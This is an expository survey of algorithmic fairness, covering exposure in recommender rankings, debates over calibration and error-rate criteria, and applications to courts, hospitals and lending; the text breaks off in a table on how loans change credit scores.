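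Greenwood and colleagues prove that fairness to items can make bad estimates much more harmful to the worst-off user. In their model, a system that ignores fairness to items can limit that user's loss to half of the value that correct estimates would have given. Under the strictest fairness to items, the loss can come arbitrarily close to all of that value, even though the system is designed to help the worst-off user. This worst case did not appear in their arXiv test, where they hid the histories of 10% of readers. Those readers got poor recommendations with or without fairness to papers, so adding the fairness rule could not make their recommendations much worse.

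A service loses less total value if it shows neglected items to people who don't mind them. If three of the eight fans of X valued Y at 0.9, equal exposure would reduce the total value only from 10 to 9.7. *Who Pays?* (2022) warns that this gives users a reason to appear less flexible than they are. Each of those three could avoid Y by pretending to dislike it, and someone who minds more would have to hear it instead.

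Some fairness rules make users worse off without making exposure more equal. *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance* (Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2021) proves that exposure in proportion to relevance can both lower users' total value and make exposure less equal. Suppose three users each have a different favourite song, which they value at 1. The second and third users also value the first user's favourite at 0.5, and nobody values any other song. If everyone hears their favourite, all three songs get equal exposure and the total value is 3. But the first song has a total relevance of 2, compared with 1 for each of the others, so proportional exposure gives it half of the total. The second and third users must then hear it a quarter of the time, and the total value falls to 2.75.

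Equality among users can be even more wasteful on dating sites, where the users are also the items. Do and colleagues prove that in some such markets, with as few as five people, perfect equality is possible only if nobody gets any benefit, although other rankings would leave everyone better off. They prefer to maximise a sum in which a gain counts for more when it goes to someone worse off. This method never lowers one person's result unless someone else gains, but it can still greatly reduce the total benefit. In a test that recommended mutual followers to 13,000 Twitter users, an extreme setting more than doubled the benefit to the worst-off tenth but cut the total by over 60%.

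### Can fair exposure leave an item worse off?

A job candidate gains little from being seen by employers who want someone else. Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Fair Ranking as Fair Division*, therefore measure an item's benefit by how many users both see it and find it relevant. In a version of their example with two employers and two candidates, the first employer has an 80% chance of finding candidate 1 suitable and a 30% chance for candidate 2. The second employer's chances are 50% and 40%. Each employer notices only the candidate ranked first.

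| Rule | Benefit to candidate 1 | Benefit to candidate 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 1.30 | 0 | 1.30 |
| Exposure in proportion to relevance | 0.95 | 0.28 | 1.23 |
| Random order | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Largest product of benefits | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |

The candidates' total relevance is 1.3 and 0.7, so candidate 2 gets an exposure of 0.7 under proportionality. The site places all of it with the second employer, who likes candidate 2 better than the first employer does, but the benefit is still only 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. Candidate 2 would do better under a random order, and would also do better with candidate 1's places, with a benefit of 0.42. In fair division, the study of how to share goods among people who value them differently, a person who would do better with someone else's share is said to have envy.

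Saito and Joachims prove that the problem can grow with the market. In one of their examples, with 100 users and 100 items, the least relevant item gets at most 4% of the benefit it would get from a random order. It would get at least 50 times its current benefit if it had the most relevant item's places in the rankings. The example is extreme, however, because no user finds the least relevant item more than 1% relevant. Whether that item should get as much as a random order would give it is a question of values. A random order is a better baseline for a hiring site that has vetted every candidate than for a music service that accepts any upload.

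Their remedy, in the last row of the table, is to maximise the product of the items' benefits. A single zero would make the product zero, so the system must give every item some benefit. If only the first place counts, this method always prevents envy and gives every item at least as much as a random order would. For longer lists, the guarantee is approximate and requires each item to have enough close substitutes.

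In simulations with 100 users and 50 items, when popularity was most lopsided, fair exposure gave 40% of items over a tenth less benefit than a random order would. Under the product rule, almost no items lost that much. But the product rule served users worse than fair exposure, and the gap grew as popularity became more lopsided. A compromise that gives more relevant items more weight in the product cut envy by over 40% compared with fair exposure, and served users at most about 4% worse. On one real dataset, the compromise served users slightly better than fair exposure but caused more envy.

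### Groups and individuals

The average quality of recommendations can be the same for men and women even if half of each group gets excellent lists and the other half gets useless ones. *Stairway to Fairness* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) measured how much group-level and individual-level results differ in practice. The study used four small open language models from 2024 (GLM-4-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) to recommend films, jobs and musicians. One type of prompt gave a user's history, and the other added three personal attributes, such as gender, age and occupation, which made eight combinations of model and prompt for each of the three datasets.

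The researchers grouped users by all three attributes combined and calculated the average quality of each group's lists. They applied the nine existing measures of fairness between user groups, including the range, the standard deviation and the Gini index, plus the Atkinson index from research on income. Three of these (the standard deviation, Gini and Atkinson) can also compare individual users. GLM-4-9B had the best results overall on films and music. These are its figures with the prompts that left out personal attributes.

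| | Films | Jobs | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users tested | 620 | 523 | 16,611 |
| Groups | 12 | 36 | 29 |
| Average list quality (NDCG) | 0.231 | 0.041 | 0.462 |
| Gini between groups | 0.130 | 0.828 | 0.162 |
| Gini between individuals | 0.705 | 0.956 | 0.462 |

Inequality was greater between individuals than between groups in all 24 tests. On films, the Gini index ranged from 0.130 to 0.275 between groups and from 0.705 to 0.799 between individuals. Dividing users by more attributes increased inequality between groups but generally left inequality within them about the same. GLM-4-9B's Atkinson index on films was 0.015 between groups and 0.636 between individuals, so almost all the inequality was among people in the same group.

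Most of the inequality in the film result comes from the 62% of users who scored zero because their lists contained no film that counted as relevant. Even if all the other lists had been equally good, the Gini index would have been 0.62. Some of those zeros are probably bad luck, because a film that a user would have liked but hadn't yet watched counted as irrelevant. The actual figure of 0.705 therefore probably overstates how unequally the model served people. Averaging over groups smooths out this luck along with any real unfairness, but it does so less when groups are small. In the jobs data, the typical group had seven members and only 5% of users got a relevant job, which helps explain why even the groups looked very unequal.

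An auditor cannot use a measure of fairness between individuals in place of one between groups. Rampisela and colleagues found no individual measure that consistently ranked the eight combinations in nearly the same order as any group measure. On films, GLM-4-9B without personal attributes had the lowest standard deviation between groups but the highest between individuals. The combination with the lowest standard deviation between individuals also gave the worst recommendations, because it served most people about equally badly. Adding personal attributes to the prompt usually changed little, although it reduced Ministral-8B's quality on music from 0.310 to 0.208.

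Equal group averages can hide unequal results for individuals as a matter of arithmetic, but the measured size of the difference could change with newer models, though Rampisela and colleagues found similar results for two conventional recommenders. Focusing on individuals does not guarantee fairness between groups either. When Seputis and colleagues maximised either the average user's result or the worst-off user's, the recommendations for disadvantaged groups were still 20–40% less relevant than those for advantaged groups.

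### One list and many lists

A service can also apply a fairness rule to each list or to all its lists together. Suppose five of the ten music users prefer X and five prefer Y. If everyone gets their favourite, the artists have equal exposure and the total value is 10. If the service must instead give both artists an equal chance with every user, exposure is still equal but the total value falls to 7.5. Do and colleagues prove more generally that imposing fairness on each list separately can reduce the value users get without changing the items' total exposure.

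Lists that are fair when taken together can each be one-sided, as with image searches for "CEO". Suppose a hiring site has two female candidates, Ana and Beth, and two male candidates, Carl and Dan, and shows each employer two of them in order. It could show half of the employers Ana then Beth, and the other half Carl then Dan. Or it could show half Ana then Dan, and the other half Carl then Beth. Each candidate's chance of appearing in each position is the same under both plans, so any measure based on average exposure gives the same result. But employers see both a man and a woman only under the second plan.

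In *User Fairness, Item Fairness, and Diversity for Rankings in Two-Sided Markets*, Wang and Joachims (2020) use this property to distinguish fairness from diversity, which they define as how well a single list covers the different things a user might want. They show that user fairness, item fairness and diversity are independent goals, and that an algorithm designed for one can harm the other two. Their system therefore first sets how much exposure each item should get, then chooses the most varied lists it can find that provide that exposure. In the hiring example, the site could switch to the second plan without changing any candidate's exposure.

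### When relevance is uncertain

All these calculations treat relevance as known, but a real service has only estimates. In *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021) consider two products with ten reviews each and average ratings of 3.9 and 3.8 stars. The ratings are weak evidence that the first product is better, so always listing it first would be unfair to the second. They propose that, for every *k*, an item's chance of ranking in the top *k* should be at least the probability that it belongs there. If the first product has a 60% chance of being the better one, it should come first 60% of the time.

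In the example, the rule reverses the order 40% of the time, so the top product customers see has an expected rating 0.04 stars lower. Singh and colleagues tested the method on film ratings and at a 2020 computer science conference, where half of the attendees who used a paper recommender got the fairer rankings. Users lost little in either test. Singh and colleagues present the rule as an axiom, which they cannot prove, and it conflicts with giving items exposure in proportion to their relevance. If the site knew that the products' true qualities were 3.9 and 3.8, the rule would always put the first one on top, while proportionality would give the two almost equal exposure.

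Uncertainty can also differ between groups. Suppose an employer has 100 applicants from each of two groups and wants to interview 50 people. Half of each group is suitable. The employer knows which members of group A are suitable, but can only give everyone in group B a score of 0.5. If the employer picks the applicants with the highest scores, all 50 places go to group A.

Interviewing 25 people from each group would not fully solve this. All 25 from A would be suitable, but only about 12 or 13 from B would be, so a suitable applicant from A would have a 50% chance of an interview and one from B a 25% chance. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (2023) argues instead for selecting an equal share of each group's expected relevance, which here means its expected number of suitable applicants. The employer would interview about 17 people from A and 33 from B, giving suitable applicants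 in both groups about a one in three chance. About 33 of those interviewed would be suitable, compared with 37 or 38 under equal numbers and 50 if the employer sorted by score.

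## Is one criterion the right one everywhere?

The conflicts between criteria would matter much less if fairness required only one of them, because a bank or a hiring site could then satisfy that one and ignore the rest. Some philosophers think there is one such criterion, usually calibration within groups. Others defend criteria based on errors, or doubt that algorithms should be judged by comparing groups at all.

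### Coins and rooms

Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) contains the best-known argument for calibration. In its main example, people are randomly given weighted coins, each labelled with its chance of landing heads, and then randomly assigned to room A or room B. An algorithm predicts whose coin will land heads. It uses the number on the label as the risk score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. The algorithm does not use room assignments, and no other method could be expected to predict as well. Hedden concludes that the algorithm is perfectly fair.

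Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coin labels | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Base rate (heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

Hedden examines eleven criteria, and this algorithm violates ten of them, including demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity. The violations occur because the coins in room A are further from 50:50 and so easier to predict, not because base rates differ, since half the coins in each room land heads. The algorithm satisfies only calibration, because a coin labelled 0.6 lands heads 60% of the time in either room. One fair algorithm that violates a criterion shows that fairness does not require it, although Hedden allows that a violation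 may still be evidence of unfairness.

One example that fails to rule out calibration does not show that it is necessary, so Hedden argues for it separately. If a score of 0.7 meant a 70% risk in one group and a 50% risk in another, a judge who took scores at face value would treat people differently because of their group. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* objects that in ordinary hiring nobody thinks a lack of calibration amounts to unfair bias, and that algorithms should not face a different standard. This comparison is not decisive because interviewers rarely give numerical scores, and applicants therefore seldom find out that the same rating means different things for different groups.

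Rooms are also very unlike races. Nobody has suffered for being in room A, and being there doesn't affect how a coin lands. Hedden replies that a counterexample need not be realistic, and offers a version with real people, in which borrowers, with whatever advantages and disadvantages they have had, are assigned to rooms at random. A calibrated algorithm could again violate the other criteria without being unfair to anyone because of their room.

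Hedden's example assigns people to rooms at random, but some philosophers think that a group's history changes what fairness requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "evidentiary unfairness", in which poor people who would repay a loan often lack the features that would show it, so a lender judges them by their neighbourhood. Random assignment does not put one room at this disadvantage. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a reply to Hedden which holds that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness criteria. A coin's label gives that coin's own chance of landing heads, whereas a lender scores an applicant using records of what other people did.

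Hedden's example therefore refutes the view that error rates must match between any two groups. Someone who requires equal error rates only between racial groups can accept the example, but then has to explain why a history of injustice makes equal error rates necessary.

Even if Hedden's argument succeeded, it would leave much of the question open for rankings, because it is about predictions, and how to divide exposure is a decision about how to use them. In Singh and Joachims's example of six job applicants, the relevance scores could be perfectly calibrated for men and women, and the women would still get 45% less exposure because of a 0.03 gap in relevance.

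### The many groups one person belongs to

Defenders of calibration often say it ensures that a score "means the same thing" for everyone. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that calibration cannot do this because each person belongs to many groups. The table covers eight hypothetical groups of equal size, whose members all have a risk score of 8 out of 10, and gives the share of each group for whom the outcome is true.

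| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The score is calibrated by race and by age, since the average risk is 80% for Black people, white people, 35-year-olds and 20-year-olds. It is not calibrated by sex, since the average risk is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily, a 20-year-old white woman, has a risk of 80% based on her race or her age, 67.5% based on her sex, and 70% based on all three together. Philosophers call the choice between such figures the reference class problem, and it has no agreed solution.

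A judge can use calibration by race to interpret Emily's score only if race is the right class for her, and nobody has shown that it is. Calibrating for more groups helps but cannot fully solve the problem, because the people an imperfect algorithm gets wrong are themselves a group. Hu adds that a judge who knew the right class for every person could look up the risk directly and would not need calibration.

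A defender of calibration can make the narrower claim that if scores are calibrated by race, a judge who knows only a defendant's score and race has no reason to adjust the risk estimate for race. This has some value where people have long treated race as a reason for suspicion. But judges usually also know a defendant's age and sex, and race then becomes informative again. In Hu's table, a score of 8 means a 60% risk for a 20-year-old Black woman and a 70% risk for a 20-year-old white woman.

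Hu's argument applies to competing criteria as well as to calibration, because the same problem arises whenever someone uses a group average to reassure an individual. Hu also leaves open other uses for calibration, such as detecting problems that need investigation.

Stewart (2024), in *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness*, compares what fairness criteria would require if they held for every possible group. Calibration would require perfect prediction. Equalized odds, applied to average scores, would require only that everyone with the same outcome get the same score. An algorithm could do that by giving every future reoffender a score of 0.2 and everyone else 0.8, which is backwards. Stewart concludes that perfect prediction would be enough for fair assessment, but treating like cases alike would not.

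### Scores that follow base rates

Benjamin Eva argued in 2022 that fairness does not require calibration either. In an example that Hu reproduces, an algorithm scores drivers' risk by credit history alone, and the four groups are the same size.

| | Actual risk | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 3.75% | 5% |
| Young, bad credit | 3.75% | 10% |
| Old, good credit | 2.5% | 5% |
| Old, bad credit | 5% | 10% |

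The scores are not calibrated by age. Among drivers with a score of 5%, the young have a higher risk than the old, but among those with a score of 10%, they have a lower risk. These differences offset each other because young and old drivers have the same average risk and the same average score, so Eva considers the algorithm fair to both age groups.

Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, restates the criterion that Eva would use instead, base rate tracking:

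Average score in A − average score in B = base rate in A − base rate in B

In the hiring example, where 60% of group A and 30% of group B are qualified, the average scores would have to differ by exactly 30 percentage points. A larger gap would exaggerate the difference between the groups, and a smaller one would understate it. Like the individual fairness of Dwork and colleagues, Eva's criterion requires a relevant difference to justify different treatment, but it does not require measuring how similar two people are.

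Hu doubts that the drivers' algorithm is fair. Credit history does not predict risk among young drivers, yet the algorithm sorts them by it. An old driver with good credit gets the same score as a young driver whose risk is 50% higher, and does not benefit from the leniency shown to old drivers with bad credit. The scores are also twice the actual risk on average. Base rate tracking cannot detect this error because it is the same in both age groups.

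The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions the intuition behind the criterion. Airports search everyone's bags even though some passengers are more likely than others to carry something forbidden, and many people think this is fairer than searching only the riskiest. Eva could answer that a search is a decision, and that airport staff can treat everyone alike while recognizing that their risks differ.

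Base rate tracking is weaker than calibration, but it still conflicts with equalized odds. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) prove in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that a score can satisfy both only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. These are the same exceptions as in the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues.

### Can an auditor isolate race?

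The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Beigang to compare only people who are alike in every relevant way except their group. If the Black and white loan applicants being compared have the same incomes, debts and payment histories, they should also repay at about the same rate. Predictive parity and equalized odds then no longer conflict.

Deciding which traits to match on is difficult. Suppose a bank refuses a Black applicant because of a low income. Matching on income compares the applicant only with white applicants who are equally poor, so the refusal looks fair. But some scholars think that lower income is part of what it is to be Black in the United States. If so, matching on income removes part of what the auditor wanted to examine. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make a similar point about sex. If an algorithm learns that mathematics graduates make good programmers,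 and society steers boys towards mathematics and girls away from it, the algorithm may be using sex even though nobody gave it that information.

Weinberger replies that researchers can still study discrimination causally if they focus on the signals of race or sex. For example, an auditor could change only the name on an application to see whether the bank reacts to it. This test would not settle whether the bank should count income against people who earn less because of past discrimination.

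### What unequal errors can show

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that predictive parity is a poor fit for fairness because it concerns what to believe about a person with a given score, whereas fairness usually concerns how to act.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared, got an A | 60 | 16 |
| Unprepared, got an A | 20 | 5 |
| Prepared, got a C | 6 | 22 |
| Unprepared, got a C | 14 | 57 |

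An A is right about 75% of the time for both women and men, and a C about 70% of the time, so an employer can trust women's and men's grades equally. Yet most unprepared women got an A, and most prepared men got a C. Hellman would compare the balance between grades that are too generous and grades that are too harsh, which is 20 to 6 for women and 5 to 22 for men.

The balance between false positives and false negatives matters because it can reflect a judgement about which error is worse. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A court that applied his rule only to white defendants would be discriminating. In ProPublica's COMPAS figures, the false positive rate is 1.6 times the false negative rate for black defendants but half the false negative rate for white defendants.

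Hellman does not think an unequal balance of errors is itself unfair, because the balance also depends on who is being assessed. In the exam, 66 of the women but only 38 of the men were prepared, so a single standard could produce different errors for the two groups. In Hedden's rooms, the algorithm makes three false positives and one false negative in room A, and four of each in room B, although it applies the same rule to every coin.

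An unequal balance of errors is a reason to check the data and to ask why base rates differ. Suppose bad schools led many Black pupils to leave early, and leaving early predicts reoffending. A court that uses this fact may predict accurately, but it "compounds" the injustice by treating people worse because others had already wronged them. A critic could say that differing base rates are reason enough to investigate. Hellman answers that the errors make investigating more important because they show how the difference affects people.

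Hellman also rejects the legal scholar Aziz Huq's suggestion that benefits to the rest of a minority could make up for harm to the defendants an algorithm misjudges. Victims of violent crime are often of the same race as the offender, so detaining more Black defendants might protect other Black people. But if the exam marked down skilled men, it would still be unfair to the men who took it, even if unskilled men who never took it faced less competition for jobs as a result.

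The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three related views, including Babic and Johnson King's view that fairness means caring equally about each group. They also look at the balance between false positives and false negatives, but they treat a difference between groups only as initial evidence of unequal care, so Hedden's rooms example does not refute their view.

Robert Long rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, but thinks a decision-maker should give equal weight to the harm that errors do to people in each group. Suppose a court regards jailing a harmless defendant as three times as bad as releasing a dangerous one. It should then jail only people whose risk is above 75%. If jail does twice as much damage to members of one group, perhaps because they are more likely to lose their homes, the threshold for them should be about 86%. One objection is that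 two defendants with a risk of 80% would then be treated differently because of their group, even if both had secure homes. The court could avoid this by considering each defendant's own circumstances, if it knew them. Different thresholds change the decision but not the prediction, so Hedden has no reason to object to them, and even suggests them as one possible remedy.

For Lazar and Stone, a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and someone could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. They think the unfairness is especially serious when past injustice caused the gap. Hedden's algorithm is wrong about 20% of the people in room A and 40% of those in room B, but it passes their test because nobody could predict the coin flips any better. A lender whose scores are less accurate for black borrowers would fail if better data could fix the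 problem. Lazar and Stone don't specify how much worse the predictions for white borrowers could become before the change was unreasonable.

### Judging a rule by its results

Corbett-Davies and colleagues object to choosing by parity at all. In the 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, they judge policies by their consequences and show that parity rules can harm the groups they are meant to protect. In the abstract of his talk *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, co-author Sharad Goel recommends treating similarly risky people similarly, based on the most accurate risk estimates available.

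Hedden's numbers can be used to illustrate how the harm arises. Suppose the people in the rooms are borrowers, and heads means that they repay. A borrower gains 1 from a loan they repay and loses 1 from a loan they default on. If the bank lends to everyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying, the expected total gain is 6 in room A and 2 in room B. But the bank lends to 60% of room A and only 50% of room B. To satisfy demographic parity, it could lend to two more people in room B, each with a 40% chance of repaying, which would reduce room B's expected gain to 1.6. Or it could refuse two people in room A, which would reduce room A's expected gain to 5 without helping anyone in room B.

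The answer changes if other consequences count. If a loan to a small business also creates jobs nearby, the two extra loans might be worth making. An approach based on consequences can include such benefits, but someone has to decide how much they are worth. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) cites the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that administrators cannot rank their values in the abstract, but discover them only by choosing between actual policies.

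Weighing consequences can also lead to conclusions that comparing groups would not. Narayanan describes a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. The answers implied that even short detention is so harmful that no existing risk tool can identify anyone dangerous enough to justify it.

### Looking beyond one decision

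Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, accepts the theorems but thinks they seem so troubling only because researchers study one decision in isolation. Two conditions around the decision create the dilemma: an oppressed group more often has the feature that counts against people, and the decision seriously harms those who have it.

Each condition suggests a reform. In college admissions, a government could fund schools more equally, so Black and white applicants arrive with more similar qualifications. It could also create more ways to live comfortably without a degree, so a rejection matters less. The first reform would weaken the mathematical conflict, since Elzayn and Goldin's total shrinks as base rates converge. The second would leave the conflict in place but make its consequences less severe.

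Green also argues that perfect prediction would not be enough for justice. A perfect risk score would satisfy both calibration and equalized odds. But if past and present discrimination has led more Black people to commit crimes, courts that used the score would still jail a larger share of Black defendants, and its accuracy would make this look fair.

The main difficulty with Green's approach is that better schools take years to affect admissions, and a college still has to choose this year's students. Hedden agrees with Green that the best remedy may lie outside the algorithm, and compares the problem to a charge for driving in a busy city, which burdens poor drivers most. A government could keep the charge and cut taxes for people on low incomes. Hedden would still call the algorithm fair, while Green thinks the label distracts from the injustice around it.

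In a study described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lambrecht and Tucker found that more men than women saw an advertisement for careers in science and technology, although the advertiser had not asked for this. They suspected that other advertisers were paying more to reach women. If so, someone who checked only how well the system predicted interest in the advertisement could miss why fewer women saw it.

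### What each person is owed

Nearly all of these arguments depend on comparing people or groups. People can also make a non-comparative complaint, that someone deserves better treatment regardless of how others are treated. Some philosophers call this a matter of justice and use "fairness" only for comparisons.

Narayanan argues that comparisons between groups have crowded out other complaints. Even if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS, people could still object to jailing someone for a crime they have not committed, or to relying on a score that defendants can hardly understand or challenge. In hiring, companies advertise that their software has passed checks for bias, but Narayanan knows of no company that has let outsiders test whether its software predicts performance at work. When journalists tested one program that rates video interviews, adding a bookshelf to the background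 greatly raised the score. Having to perform for software like this could be demeaning for all applicants, even if it treated every group equally.

Hellman is sceptical of the non-comparative claim that everyone has a right to the most accurate test available, but other non-comparative claims are harder to dismiss. If one bank's algorithm wrongly learns that people called Jamila don't repay loans, Jamila can go to another bank. Creel and Hellman argue that this kind of arbitrary mistake becomes a moral problem when every lender uses the same software and Jamila can't borrow anywhere.

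Comparisons between groups still matter when everyone receives a minimum standard of treatment, because a court could give all defendants a proper hearing and still be harsher to one group. Measuring gaps between groups has also had practical results. Narayanan credits public scrutiny and legal pressure with several changes, including Amazon's decision to scrap a gender-biased program that rated job applications. Narayanan would keep fairness metrics as warning signs, but never as targets that a system must meet.

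Some cases support both kinds of complaint. Noble found that searches for "Black girls" returned mostly pornography. Those results are demeaning whatever other searches return, and they are also unequal if searches for white girls return something else.

### Disputes about meaning and disputes about facts

Everyone who discusses Hedden's rooms knows all the facts about the coins, so any disagreement about whether the algorithm is fair must be about what fairness means. So are the disputes over whether fairness concerns beliefs or actions, and whether it is owed to groups or individuals. Hu points out that philosophers often respond to one another while discussing different things. Eva is concerned with fairness to groups, Hedden with unfairness to individuals because of their group, and Long with fair procedures, so they may disagree less than they seem to.

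People can also agree about what fairness means but disagree about how much it matters. The handbook chapter *Fairness* accepts that calibration captures a compelling idea of fairness, but argues that fairness has no value when the institutions around a decision are unjust. It agrees with Hedden about the concept but is closer to Green on what to do.

Other disputes depend on evidence. Setting Long's thresholds requires knowing how much a wrongful detention harms people in each group. Lazar and Stone need to know whether better data would make a model more accurate for the disadvantaged group. Hellman's suspicion about error rates is stronger if police are more likely to arrest Black offenders than white offenders who commit the same crimes, because the difference in base rates would then be partly false. Narayanan admits that the claim that small improvements in fairness delay deeper reform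 is hard to test.

The dispute over Beigang's matched pairs is partly factual and partly conceptual. Researchers can measure how much of the difference in loan decisions disappears when they match applicants by income, but they cannot determine from that figure whether income is separate from race or part of it.

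## How does the setting change which criterion fits?

A court, a hospital and a music service could share one idea of fairness and still need different criteria, because their decisions have different effects on people. The choice of criterion depends partly on whether a positive decision helps or harms the person, whether the records are reliable, and what happens to people afterwards.

### Punishment or help

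The dispute over COMPAS was about jail, but a court could use the same scores to offer drug treatment or job training to everyone with a higher-risk rating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Mayson and Grant with observing that the higher false positive rate for Black defendants seems unfair if a high rating leads to jail, but not if it leads to services.

In ProPublica's figures, which group has the stronger complaint depends on whether a higher-risk rating leads to jail or to help. If it leads to jail, the errors that matter most to defendants are those about people who would not have reoffended. The court would jail 44.8% of the black defendants in this group and 23.5% of the white defendants. If the rating leads to help, someone who gets it by mistake loses little, but people who reoffend after a low rating have a grievance because they missed help that might have kept them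 out of trouble. They make up 47.7% of white reoffenders and 28.0% of black reoffenders, so white defendants now have the stronger complaint, even though the scores and mistakes are the same. A court therefore has most reason to compare false positive rates when the rating leads to punishment, and true positive rates (the equal opportunity criterion) when it leads to help.

The reversal depends on the help being welcome and plentiful. A compulsory programme takes up people's evenings and marks them as likely criminals, so a false positive becomes a harm again. If there are only 50 places, each one given to someone who didn't need it is unavailable to someone who did, so the court has a reason to look at positive predictive value too. The argument also rests on an intuition about an imagined policy. The court can use it to choose which error to compare, but not to decide how large a gap is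 acceptable.

### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Comparing error rates makes sense only if the recorded outcome is the one that matters. A well-known failure is US software that used the cost of care as a proxy for the need for it. In a 2019 paper in *Science*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital. Patients with scores in the top 3% automatically became candidates for a programme of extra care.

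The scores were well calibrated as predictions of cost. But at the cut-off for the programme, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the cut-off. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that this share would have been 46.5% if the hospital had replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off.

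Demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates, would have reduced the number of Black patients selected here. Black patients were 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those selected, so the software selected them about one and a half times as often as white patients. A second measurement, of health itself, exposed the problem. The software's manufacturer then confirmed the finding on its own national data. A version that predicted health as well as cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, by 84%.

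Most auditors have no second measurement, so they have to make an assumption about how the records relate to the truth. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, describe two such assumptions. They distinguish the qualities a decision should depend on, such as an applicant's ability, from the features a college can observe, such as test scores. The first assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that people's observed features differ by nearly the same amount as their true qualities. The second, "we're all equal", is that the true qualities have nearly the same distribution in every group, so a large gap in test scores between groups must come from the way the college observes people.

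Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for 60 places on a college course, and 40 people in group A and 20 in group B score above the level the course requires. The college can use one cut-off for everyone or admit the 30 highest scorers from each group.

| | If the scores are accurate | If the groups are alike and the test underrates B |
|---|---|---|
| People able to do the course | 40 in A, 20 in B | 40 in A, 40 in B |
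| One cut-off (40 from A, 20 from B) | Admits everyone who is able | Rejects 20 able people, all from B |
| Equal shares (30 from each) | Rejects 10 able people, all from A, and admits 10 who are not able | Rejects 20 able people, 10 from each group |

Friedler and colleagues prove a general version of this pattern. If observed features closely reflect people's true qualities ("what you see is what you get"), individual fairness based on those features also treats people fairly according to their true qualities. In the proof, observation and the decision rule each change the distance between two people by at most a small amount, so the total change is at most the sum of those amounts. If the groups are alike in their true qualities, demographic parity and similar group criteria prevent discrimination between them. Each approach can fail when its assumption is false.

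The college sees 40 high scores in one group and 20 in the other under either assumption, so the scores alone can't show which is true. Outside evidence can help. Friedler and colleagues cite research which found that verbal questions in the SAT, a US admissions test, worked differently for African-American students. The answer also depends on what the college wants to reward. A test might measure an 18-year-old's preparation accurately but their potential at birth very badly. Some people adopt "we're all equal" without believing it is literally true, because they think a college should not penalize applicants for differences caused by bad schools.

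Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, reach similar conclusions about group criteria by asking when a decision amplifies a disparity. In the hiring example, where base rates differ by 30 points, equal error rates limit the gap in selection rates to 30 points. Equalized odds therefore prevents amplification if the records are accurate. If the groups are really alike, the true disparity is zero and any gap in selection rates amplifies it, which supports demographic parity. Predictive parity does not prevent amplification. An employer could select all 60 qualified people from A and only one from B. Everyone selected would be qualified, so predictive parity would hold, but the gap in selection rates would be 59 points.

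The same choice applies to rankings. A job site that trusts its relevance scores has reason to prefer exposure in proportion to relevance, and one that thinks the groups are equally good has reason to prefer equal exposure.

*Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) notes that the two assumptions contradict each other whenever the records differ between groups. But both can be false at once, as they were in the hospital. Cost was a distorted record of need, and the Black patients were sicker on average, so the groups were not alike. An auditor who treats the two assumptions as the only options could miss that both are false.

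### What happens afterwards

A loan can hurt the person who gets it. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, ask whether fairness criteria leave a disadvantaged group better off once its members have repaid or defaulted. They measure this by the change in the group's average credit score:

Δμ = Σ π(*x*) × τ(*x*) × Δ(*x*)

Here π(*x*) is the share of the group with score *x*, τ(*x*) is the chance that someone with that score gets a loan, and Δ(*x*) is the expected change in that person's score if they get one.

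Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A loan then improves the expected score of anyone with more than a 75% chance of repaying. The bank gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default, so it expects to profit only from people with more than an 83% chance. In a disadvantaged group of 100 people, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have an 80% chance, and so on down to 50%. The bank lends first to the people most likely to repay.

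| Share of the group that gets loans | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|
| 20% (the bank's own choice) | +6 |
| 40% | +8 |
| 60% | +6 |
| 80% | 0 |
| 90% | −5 |
| 100% | −10 |

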